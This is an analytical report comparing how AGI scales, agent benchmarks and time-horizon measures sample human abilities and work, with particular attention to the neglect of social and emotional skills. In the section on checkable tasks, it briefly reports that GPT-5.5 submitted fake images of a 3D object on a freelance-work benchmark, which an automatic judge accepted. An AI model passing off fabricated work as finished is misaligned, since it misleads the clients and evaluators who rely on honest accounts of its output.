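| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind the score and give a few examples of each, but leave graders to use the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions. A company therefore can't raise a model's score just by training it on one published test, and graders can reword questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. However, two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

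The scale compares AI with a hypothetical person who scores 100% by being highly proficient in every ability on the list. This is a higher standard than having a college degree. A graduate who had forgotten all her calculus would lose 2%, and one with no sense of rhythm would lose 1%. Without scores from real graduates, we can't tell how far GPT-5's 57% is from theirs. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

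The two scores are also old. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. AI companies have released much more capable models since, so the 57% score doesn't show what AI can do now. It still helps show how the measure works.

### How much of the AGI score is social?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that interpersonal skills are spread across their list, which has no separate heading for social ability. They put theory of mind (working out what others believe, want, intend or feel) under on-the-spot reasoning, where it is worth 2%. In one sample question, a woman picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The task is to judge whether she is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Cognitive empathy (understanding what another person feels) is part of common sense, which is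 also worth 2%. Recognising emotion in a face is part of the perception of images and video, which is worth 4%.

These parts of the test make up 8% of the total, but much of that has little to do with other people. The two sample questions for common sense are about the glass bottle and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Image perception includes judging whether the events in a video are physically plausible. Emotion also appears under speed, where one task is to choose the angriest-sounding voice as quickly as possible.

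GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind and common sense but only half marks for image perception. The published score doesn't show whether it lost those marks on faces or on something else.

All of these tasks involve recognising a feeling or a belief. A model could score 100% on them without being tested on whether it can act on what it recognises, for example by calming an angry customer or breaking bad news to a family.

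CHC theory has a place for such abilities. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave nearly 700 college students a test of emotional intelligence and a battery of ordinary ability tests, and found that emotional intelligence fit the theory's structure as another broad ability. Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew's 2018 handbook chapter on the theory lists it as a tentative broad ability, which includes managing emotions as well as perceiving and understanding them. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, cite the chapter.

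The evidence for emotional intelligence as a separate broad ability is newer and thinner than the evidence for, say, visual processing. That would be a reason to leave it out of a scale limited to well-established abilities, but the scale includes theory of mind, which isn't an established CHC ability either.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew their list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science without relying on a single theory, so they could use evidence other than correlations between test scores. For example, some people with amnesia can learn a new skill by practising it but can't remember new facts, which suggests that the two kinds of learning are separate. The list has a separate entry for learning by practice.

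Eight of the ten faculties are building blocks: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation (producing text, speech and actions), metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and self-restraint). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several building blocks.

To score a system, evaluators would give it many tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that no model could train on them, and ask an independent party to audit the tasks and results. The tasks should vary in format as well as difficulty, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of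 an American high-school diploma. The evaluators would then calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

A system's percentile rank does not rise in proportion to its marks. If nearly all adults score between 80 and 90 on a test, a system that improves from 79 to 91 overtakes nearly all of them by gaining 12 marks. A system that improves from 20 to 60 gains 40 marks but still scores below almost everyone.

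Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. That sounds like a modest standard, but few people would meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of being above the median in all of them would be:

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the real figure would be higher. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, it would be 1 in 11. A machine could therefore fail to meet the standard and still have fewer weak spots than most people.

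So far the protocol is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of hypothetical systems. They say that existing tests have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers to write new tests.

Their detailed list covers much more of social cognition than the AGI score does. It includes social perception (reading faces, voices and body language), theory of mind, and social skills. The social skills they name are cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, and they note that the last two could be harmful in some contexts.

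All four named skills are ways of getting something done with or through other people. The list doesn't include comforting someone or managing emotions, whether one's own or another person's. An evaluator could perhaps fit comforting under the general definition of social skills, which is recognising, understanding and acting on social norms, since people expect a friend to console them. But if an evaluator wrote tasks only for the named skills, a system that bargains, persuades and bluffs better than nearly everyone would get a very high percentile for social cognition. The tasks wouldn't test how it would talk to a grieving widow. Hernández-Orallo's list of 14 abilities does include controlling emotion, so a general list can cover it.

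Burnell and colleagues also leave a system's propensities out of the ten faculties, though they want evaluators to measure them too. Propensities are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, and the paper's examples include how willing it is to take risks and how it interacts with people. The distinction matters for care, because a system that can write a kind reply when asked for one may not do so when a user mentions that her father has died. Adding more emotional tasks wouldn't show whether it would if they all asked for kindness directly.

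### The OECD's nine scales

According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, its scales represent the full range of abilities that people use to perform job tasks, so they include physical abilities. The nine scales cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; memory, knowledge and learning; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence (acting independently in a physical setting). Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability.

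The ratings rest on several kinds of evidence. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says that, ideally, formal tests with comparable results for people and machines would support every scale. No such tests exist for many abilities, including social interaction and creativity. For these, the OECD's experts used other available evidence, including competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

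The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places AI, as of November 2024, at level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It places AI at level 2 on its other scales.

Each of these nine ratings shows the best that some AI system could do, and no system could do all of it, so together they aren't the cognitive profile of any one machine. The level 3 for creativity reflects systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while the experts put language models at level 2. The level 3 for language is based on the type of model behind ChatGPT, and the rating for manipulation is based on robot arms in factories.

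For social interaction, the OECD describes the levels partly in terms of emotion:

| Level | What the AI does with emotion | Examples of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies on basic emotional cues and scripted responses | Detect that someone is present |
| 2 | Detects emotions through tone and context | Recognise individuals, apply past experience to a recurring problem |
| 3 | Engages in "basic emotional exchanges" | Take turns at a road junction, manage simple group dynamics |
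| 4 | Understands how intense an emotion is and how it affects behaviour | Attract a waiter's attention, notice that a student has lost interest, judge when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Has "deep emotional understanding" | Describe a scene from someone else's perspective, learn new social norms |

Emotion is one of seven dimensions in this scale, alongside embodiment, social memory, identity, communication, social perception and social problem solving. The OECD's experts put GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, at level 2. They credited it with a strong social memory but marked it down for having no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO is also at level 2, because it has a body and a basic identity but is worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

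A rating that puts ChatGPT level with a robot dog is hard to use as a measure of emotional ability. A text-only system could console people very well and still get a low rating because it couldn't gesture or read body language. An employer who wanted a robot for a hospital ward might reasonably care about gestures, but someone choosing a text-based helpline would not.

The OECD intends level 5, the highest level, to match human ability, but its description of social interaction at that level includes "unlimited, adaptive social memory" and the capacity to fit into any social environment, neither of which any person has. At level 5, a language system can learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data and a creative system equals world-class creators, while a vision system only has to see as well as people do. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people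 and others with experts, and that it needs to make the comparison more consistent. The inconsistency affects its suggestion that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, because most humans would not meet that benchmark.

Even the rule for awarding a level varies. In one chapter, the OECD says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, but in another it requires AI to meet only most aspects of the level's description. The difference matters for an uneven system such as a chatbot, which may meet half of the description of level 4 and fail part of level 2.

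Despite these problems, the OECD comes closest of the three to what the critics have in mind. Its experts write that when comforting people, AI offers generic reassurances instead of adjusting to the emotional weight of the situation. But they base this on judgement and examples, because they found few benchmarks that address the full complexity of social interaction. They add that people tend to believe an AI system is responding to them socially even when it isn't, so asking users how understanding it seemed may not show whether it adjusted to their situation.

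The experts also say that AI lacks theory of mind, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for it within a year. One reason may be that GPT-5 is newer than the models the OECD rated. Another is that a short written question about mouldy crisps is much easier than following what five people at a dinner table want from one another.

The OECD left the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for a first update planned for the beginning of 2026. In June 2026 the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page had a new measure that maps the scales to occupations, but no new ratings. The two-year-old ratings are therefore best read as a record of expert opinion just before reasoning models spread.

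The project's technical report contains one further scale, a draft indicator of consciousness, which the OECD left out of the public release.

### Where the lists disagree

All three groups started from research on human abilities and meant to be comprehensive, but they made different decisions about what to include.

| Ability | AGI score | DeepMind faculties | OECD scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 2% of the total | Part of social cognition | Part of social interaction |
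| Negotiation and persuasion | No entry | Part of social cognition | Persuasion and resolving conflicts appear at level 5 of problem solving |
| Comforting people | No entry | No entry | Implied in the upper levels of social interaction |
| Creativity | Partly, as producing ideas quickly | Discussed outside the ten | A scale of its own |
| Speed | 10% of the total | Discussed outside the ten | No scale of its own |
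| Moving a body | Left out | Part of generation | Manipulation and robotic intelligence |
| Touch | Left out | Named but not developed | Part of manipulation |

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". This reason is fairly persuasive for movement. Someone whose arm is paralysed by a stroke may think as well as before, and a robot with a clumsy gripper may have worked out exactly what a better gripper should do. The AGI score does include some of the thinking behind movement, such as a question about which path the zip on a pictured suitcase should follow.

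The argument is weaker for touch, because touch involves interpretation as well as a sensor. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and notices that it is rigid has recognised a pattern, much as a radiologist does when reading a scan. Hendrycks and colleagues test how well a model interprets images without testing the camera that took them. They could test how well it interprets pressure readings in the same way.

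Burnell and colleagues include motor control but don't cover touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail, for a different reason. They say it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour, though they expect them to be useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing.

The OECD's scales cover both movement and touch. An example of level 5 manipulation is helping a person get dressed. The OECD's experts put the robots of 2024 at level 2, able to pick toy blocks off a table and put them in a container. They found no benchmark that comprehensively covers levels 4 and 5, so assessing robots on the hardest physical tasks depends on expert opinion.

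Scoring movement separately would also help test Winfield's claim that human-like intelligence needs a body, because evaluators could see whether systems without bodies fall short in anything else, such as common sense or social perception. The OECD makes the claim harder to test when it gives a system a low social rating for lacking a body, because that builds part of the answer into the rating.

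Researchers also disagree about whether speed is a separate cognitive ability. CHC-based scoring counts it as one of ten abilities, and GPT-5 earned only 3 of the 10 percentage points available for it. Burnell and colleagues object that a system's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. They want evaluators to measure speed within every faculty rather than treat it as its own faculty.

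The two groups disagree more deeply about tools. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but developers can compensate by putting a long record of past conversations into the text the model reads before it answers. The model can also look facts up online to avoid inventing them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a weakness, because rereading everything takes a lot of computation and won't work for a task that needs weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system achieves, not how, and prefer to test it together with its built-in tools. They concede that if a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result measures its search ability rather than its memory.

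So the same assistant could get a poor memory score from one group and a good one from the other. Forecasters will probably prefer to include the tools when judging whether it can do a job, but researchers need to exclude them to find out what limits it.

### What a total hides

A single total turns all these decisions into one number. Suppose someone adds an eleventh ability to the AGI score, emotional intelligence, and gives it the same weight as the others. The marks now add up to 110 instead of 100. GPT-5 already has 57 of them, and it can get anything from 0 to 10 for the new ability:

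- No marks: 57 ÷ 110 = 51.8%
- Full marks: 67 ÷ 110 = 60.9%

A machine with no emotional ability would have a total score 9.1 percentage points lower than one with complete mastery. If GPT-5 scored 57% on the new ability, its total would not change.

A fall from 57% to about 52% could also have many other causes. For example, GPT-5's total in the original ten-ability version would have been 52% if it had lost half its marks for mathematics. The cause of the fall would matter a great deal to somebody choosing a tutor or a companion for a lonely relative.

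The weight given to emotion is a matter of judgement. In general, if emotional intelligence makes up a share *w* of the total and the system scores *s* per cent on it, then:

new total = (1 − *w*) × 57 + *w* × *s*

Someone who thinks emotion is as basic as all the rest of cognition might give it half the total weight. GPT-5's total would then fall between 28.5% and 78.5%, depending on how it scored on emotion. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

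Even with equal weights, the total depends on how the designer divides cognition into abilities. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all close to what schools teach, and GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 marks available for them. Combining them into a single ability worth as much as each of the others would leave eight abilities and lower GPT-5's total to 47%, even though its answers would be the same. Leaving out only speed, which DeepMind doesn't treat as a faculty, would raise the total to 60%.

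An average also lets high scores offset low ones. A system with full marks on ten of eleven abilities and zero on emotional intelligence would score 91%, and it might do excellent work as an accountant but terrible work as a hospice nurse. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly point out that a system with a total of 90% could still have no long-term memory and would function like a person with amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power.

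Reporting the lowest score instead of the average would reveal a model's weakest ability but hide its progress in others. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so they would be rated equal despite GPT-5's large gains in mathematics and reasoning.

This is the case for publishing a cognitive profile, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend alongside their total. In a profile, the eleventh ability would add a row with a score of 0 or 10 and leave the other ten rows unchanged. Readers could then weight the abilities according to what they wanted the machine for.

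Profiles have weaknesses too. The rows overlap, because a question about theory of mind also requires reasoning and general knowledge, so a low score may reflect a weakness in any of the three. A row can also hide differences, as a total can. GPT-5's 7% for on-the-spot reasoning includes full marks for theory of mind and none for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). In DeepMind's scheme, someone who negotiates very well but cannot console people could get the same score for social cognition as someone who is fairly good at both.

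A profile also doesn't reveal abilities that its designers never listed. A missing ability doesn't appear as a zero or a blank, so readers would have to know what to look for to notice the gap. Evaluators could easily fix this for emotional intelligence by adding a row now and marking it "not tested" until they have a test they trust.

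## Which kinds of human work do AI benchmarks sample?

The broad ability scales show which abilities their designers thought of, but most evidence about AI comes from narrower benchmarks. We can find out what those benchmarks cover by counting how many of their tasks involve each kind of work, such as looking after a patient or fixing a program.

### Counting the tasks

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with O*NET, a US government database that describes the work people do in 1,016 occupations. All 43 benchmarks test AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as opening files, clicking on web pages and running code.

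OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted a sample of 10,288 tasks by field and by skill, choosing every category that applied. The fields were O*NET's 23 job families, such as legal work and management. The skills were 41 activities that turn up in many different jobs, such as getting information and working with computers. GPT-5 read only a sample because many tasks in the larger benchmarks are nearly identical. Three benchmarks supply two-thirds of the full set of 72,342 tasks, and one of those three consists of 12,251 online shopping errands.

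The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the model's sorting. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% on fields and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of fields and 93% of skills. The students were judging answers the model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree. Some tasks were also vague. For example, a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing. If one label in ten were wrong, the errors couldn't produce an imbalance as large as the one Wang and colleagues found, but they could easily distort the smallest figures.

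Wang and colleagues found the benchmark tasks overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics jobs, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Much of the neglected work also happens on computers, so the fact that agents work on computers doesn't fully explain the concentration. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management gets 1.4% of the tasks. Architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and gets 0.7%, and legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%.

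The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, restates the main figure as the 92.4% of employment that lies outside programming. The figure is correct, but it doesn't mean that the benchmarks contain nothing about those jobs.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write training and test material for AI developers, has made a similar count with a stricter rule. Its paper *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides American work into 18,797 job tasks and treats a task as covered only if at least five benchmark questions match it. It finds that 29 benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. At least one task is covered in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

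Mercor calls these results provisional. They would have been higher if it had included benchmarks that the best models have already mastered and had tried to compile a complete list. Mercor also has a commercial reason to find gaps, because it would like to help fill them. The 90% figure is therefore uncertain, but the difference between computing and healthcare is much too large for these choices to explain.

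### How benchmarks can cover a skill and barely test it

Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks cover 56.5% of fields but 85.4% of skills. The skills figure seems to contradict their other figures, because it makes the benchmarks sound like a fairly complete test of human work.

A category counts as "covered" if at least one task falls into it. If one of a benchmark's 1,000 programming tasks ends with an email to the rest of the team, the benchmark covers the skill of communicating with colleagues, and adding another 1,000 programming tasks wouldn't lower its coverage. Coverage is higher for skills than for fields because a task usually belongs to a narrow kind of job but can draw on several general skills.

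A figure of 85.4% would correspond to 35 of the 41 skills, leaving six that no task involves. O*NET puts 17 of the 41 under the heading "Interacting with Others", including caring for people, resolving conflicts and coaching. So even if all six missing skills come under that heading, the benchmark tasks still involve the other 11. Some of the 17 are only loosely interpersonal, such as "performing administrative activities", so a task about filing an expense form could count as interacting with others.

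Wang and colleagues describe the coverage of this group as minimal but give no percentage. The size of the specialised benchmarks gives a rough estimate. Only two of the 43 are mainly about social behaviour, and they contain 3,900 tasks, or 5.4% of the total. All but 40 of those tasks come from Sotopia. In the sample given to GPT-5, the two benchmarks' share falls to 3.3%. These percentages don't count the interpersonal tasks that some other benchmarks include.

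At the other extreme, an unusually large number of benchmark tasks test two skills, getting information and working with computers. According to Wang and colleagues, these skills make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much it depends on the skill. Neither is unusually rare in human work, since each of the 41 skills would have 2.4% if all had equal shares.

Wang and colleagues looked at recordings of agents at work and found that they did best on self-contained activities. The agents struggled to coordinate with others, particularly on the simpler tasks.

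The interpersonal tasks that benchmarks do include may be simplified versions of the actual work. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12,464 O*NET descriptions of knowledge work into 18 activities. Teaching, advising, coordinating people and representing an organisation or client together account for 2,435 descriptions, about a fifth of the total, though this doesn't measure hours worked. Benchmarks often test such activities through a substitute, such as scheduling for coordination or writing a chat reply for advising a particular client.

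When two hospital departments need to meet, an assistant can do the scheduling by finding an hour when everyone is free. But if one department head won't come because of an argument the month before, most of the coordination is still to do.

### Measuring work by how long it takes

A count of tasks treats a ten-second question and a week-long project as equals. The time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025, puts them on one scale. METR calculates it as follows:

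1. People with the relevant skills do each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

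The curve is logistic, an S-shape that starts near 100% for very short tasks and ends near zero for very long ones. It can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(H/t)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the horizon and *s* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In practice METR estimates *H* and *s* from the results. For illustration, suppose that a system has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. For a one-hour task, log₂(4/1) = 2, so:

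p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × 2)) = 1 / 1.30 = 0.77

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that this system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

A system with a four-hour horizon fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks. An employer who wanted it to succeed 80% of the time would have to limit it to tasks of about 48 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long the system itself takes.

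*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest time horizon figures. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The number of hours is less certain than the direction. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance. The revised set had 31 tasks that METR expected to take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours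 for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

More timings would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

Statisticians have also questioned what the hours mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimated growth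 rate is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The charge of neglect depends more on the choice of tasks than on the statistics. METR's researchers have said since 2025 that their tasks are tidier than most real work. The tasks have clear goals from the start, involve no other people and produce results that a program can score. In a real software job, customers may not know what they want until they see a version they dislike, and colleagues may disagree about who is to blame for it. A system could have a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks without having dealt with either problem.

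The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on them from *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design tasks, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verbal grades show improvement, but they can't be extrapolated the way a numerical trend can. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

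These judgement tasks improve the sample by extending it beyond checkable technical work to technical work that is hard to check. But they still concern AI research, and none requires dealing with someone who is frightened, angry or in need of persuading.

### What paid work adds, and what it still leaves out

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses tasks from jobs that people are paid to do. Professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers, supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks. Other experts compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which.

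The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month later. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes its design. The index consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. Clients paid more than $144,000 for them in total, and the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work acceptable.

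| | METR time horizon | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sampled | Mostly software | Files from 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 fields |
| Judge | Usually a program | Experts in the occupation | Human reviewers |
| What counts as success | Completing the task | Matching or beating a professional's version | Work a client would accept |
| Contact with other people | None | None | None |

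Models score much higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, though both measure paid work. In GDPval's first results, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the tasks, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its much newer GPT-6 Astra. On the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate was 2.5% at launch. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 16.1%, and the next two models scored 8.3% and 6.3%.

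Some of that improvement came from the set-up. The index's developers added a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. It finished only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

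The 70.9% and 16.1% scores can both be accurate because the tests sample different work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models do easily. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects need specialist software and the ability to judge whether a building or an animation looks right. The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI across such different fields. According to 新智元, longer tasks are harder for AI in areas such as programming, but not on the Remote Labor Index.

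Both are much closer to a job than exam questions are. Of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, GDPval covers the most fields and skills, even though they counted only the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. But its tasks cover only work that can be delivered as a file. OpenAI left out physical work, tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and communication between people. A nurse's GDPval tasks can therefore include writing up a patient's condition, but not finding out from the patient that he has stopped taking his tablets because he is afraid of them.

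Each task in the Remote Labor Index starts with a finished brief and the files the freelancer received. This leaves out finding a client, working out what they want and agreeing a price. It also leaves out later conversations with the client, such as explaining a delay or talking them out of a bad idea. For many freelancers, these conversations decide whether they get hired again.

Jobs also involve a lot of background knowledge about one workplace. The research organisation Epoch AI tried to capture some of this by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch expects of people. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at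 real work?*, none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee, and those six included both models in the title. Epoch is one small organisation full of researchers, so these results are weak evidence about other workplaces, but they show that models fell short on ordinary tasks while topping most benchmarks.

### Which jobs depend on the thinly tested abilities?

For its new measure of how exposed jobs are to AI, the OECD (2026) compares what each occupation requires with what AI can do. It uses AI's ratings on its nine ability scales and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means that AI is already close to meeting the job's requirements.

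The gaps are smallest for routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that someone could write down as a procedure. A payroll clerk's job fits this description quite well. The gaps are largest for occupations that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decisions and responsibility, such as head teaching and social work.

The jobs with the largest gaps are thus largely the ones that rely on abilities the benchmarks hardly sample. These gaps are the least certain because the OECD's rating of AI's social ability rests mostly on expert judgement. If the experts underrated that ability, the measure will overstate how far AI is from doing a social worker's job, and there is no large set of test results that would reveal the mistake. There is plenty of evidence for checking the payroll clerk's gap.

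Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds a similar boundary with a different method. It estimates that language models or robots could do some part of the tasks that fill about 80% of working time, though robots could do so mostly in limited settings. The remaining work is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. The physical demands of nursing alone make it hard for present-day robots.

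Nearly every job includes some such work, so it is more than a small remainder. An accountant may spend the morning on spreadsheets and the afternoon persuading a client to stop withholding receipts. A benchmark that samples only the spreadsheet work can be a good test of the accounts but provide little evidence about whether the client would keep the firm.

### Why benchmarks favour work that can be checked

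Test designers have good reason to choose tasks like programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Two graders will give the same score, and marking thousands of attempts costs very little. Two experienced counsellors, however, might disagree about whether a conversation with a grieving relative went well, and the relative might change her mind a week later. Forecasters need to compare scores from one year to the next, which is hard when a score depends on who marked it.

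Designers also cannot simply leave the grading to a machine. The Remote Labor Index tried an automatic judge, which gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human reviewers did. In one case GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D object, and reviewers could tell only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry. 新智元 reports that the automatic judge put the systems in roughly the right order, so it may be of some use for ranking, but its percentages were badly wrong.

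Wang and colleagues grant that choosing convenient tasks has produced quick progress in methods, but they object that it also steers development, because companies train systems on the kinds of tasks they can score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers and the developer rewards the successful ones, which works best when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. The sample of tasks can therefore become biased towards those at which AI is improving fastest.

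Another reply is that benchmarks need not resemble the labour market. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that AI will earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where the best systems pay for themselves, so tests should concentrate there. Its benchmark covers 11 domains, such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately omits government, insurance and real estate. This focus is sensible for an investor, but critics are asking about human cognition, and a high score on GDPx would be no evidence about the parts of human work it leaves out.

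One defence of programming benchmarks is that programming skill carries over to other kinds of work. An agent that can program can also clean a company's sales data, build a model of a bridge or write a tool to check contracts, so a programming test may sample far more than software work. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument but say that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to other fields.

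The Remote Labor Index gives some support to the idea that gains in programming carry over to other work. Most of its projects are not programming jobs, yet the top score rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Models are also getting better at METR's judgement tasks. But the carry-over is clearly incomplete. A model scored 16% on freelance projects at a time when models were solving nearly every problem on some well-known software benchmarks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models also do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

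Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios may be far off, because he extrapolated the METR-style figures from another index of model ability rather than using METR's own measurements. He attributes the gap partly to the preference for tasks that a machine can mark, which tend to be more clear-cut than real work, even within computer science.

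All of this evidence concerns how skill carries over from one kind of technical or office work to another. Practice at debugging would understandably help with a spreadsheet, but it is less obvious why it would help someone calm an angry customer. The same models were also trained on many novels, arguments and letters of condolence, and may have learned the skill from those instead, but programming scores can't show whether they did.

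## Do emotional-intelligence tests show emotional ability in machines?

Psychologists have tests of emotional intelligence, which cover skills like knowing how to calm an angry customer. Some are questionnaires that ask people how good they are with emotions, which mostly measures their opinion of themselves. Ability tests instead give people problems to solve and score their answers. Language models score high on ability tests, so the dispute is about what those scores mean.

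### Where the right answers come from

An arithmetic problem has one correct answer, whatever anyone thinks of it. A problem about feelings doesn't, so the designers have to get an answer key from somewhere. Here is an invented item in the usual style:

> Owen's team has worked on a bid for a month. He forgets to attach one page, and the client rejects it. He apologises to everyone, then sits at his desk doing nothing. What is the most helpful thing his colleague Priya could do?
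>
> (a) Tell him that nobody minds.
> (b) Leave him alone for the afternoon.
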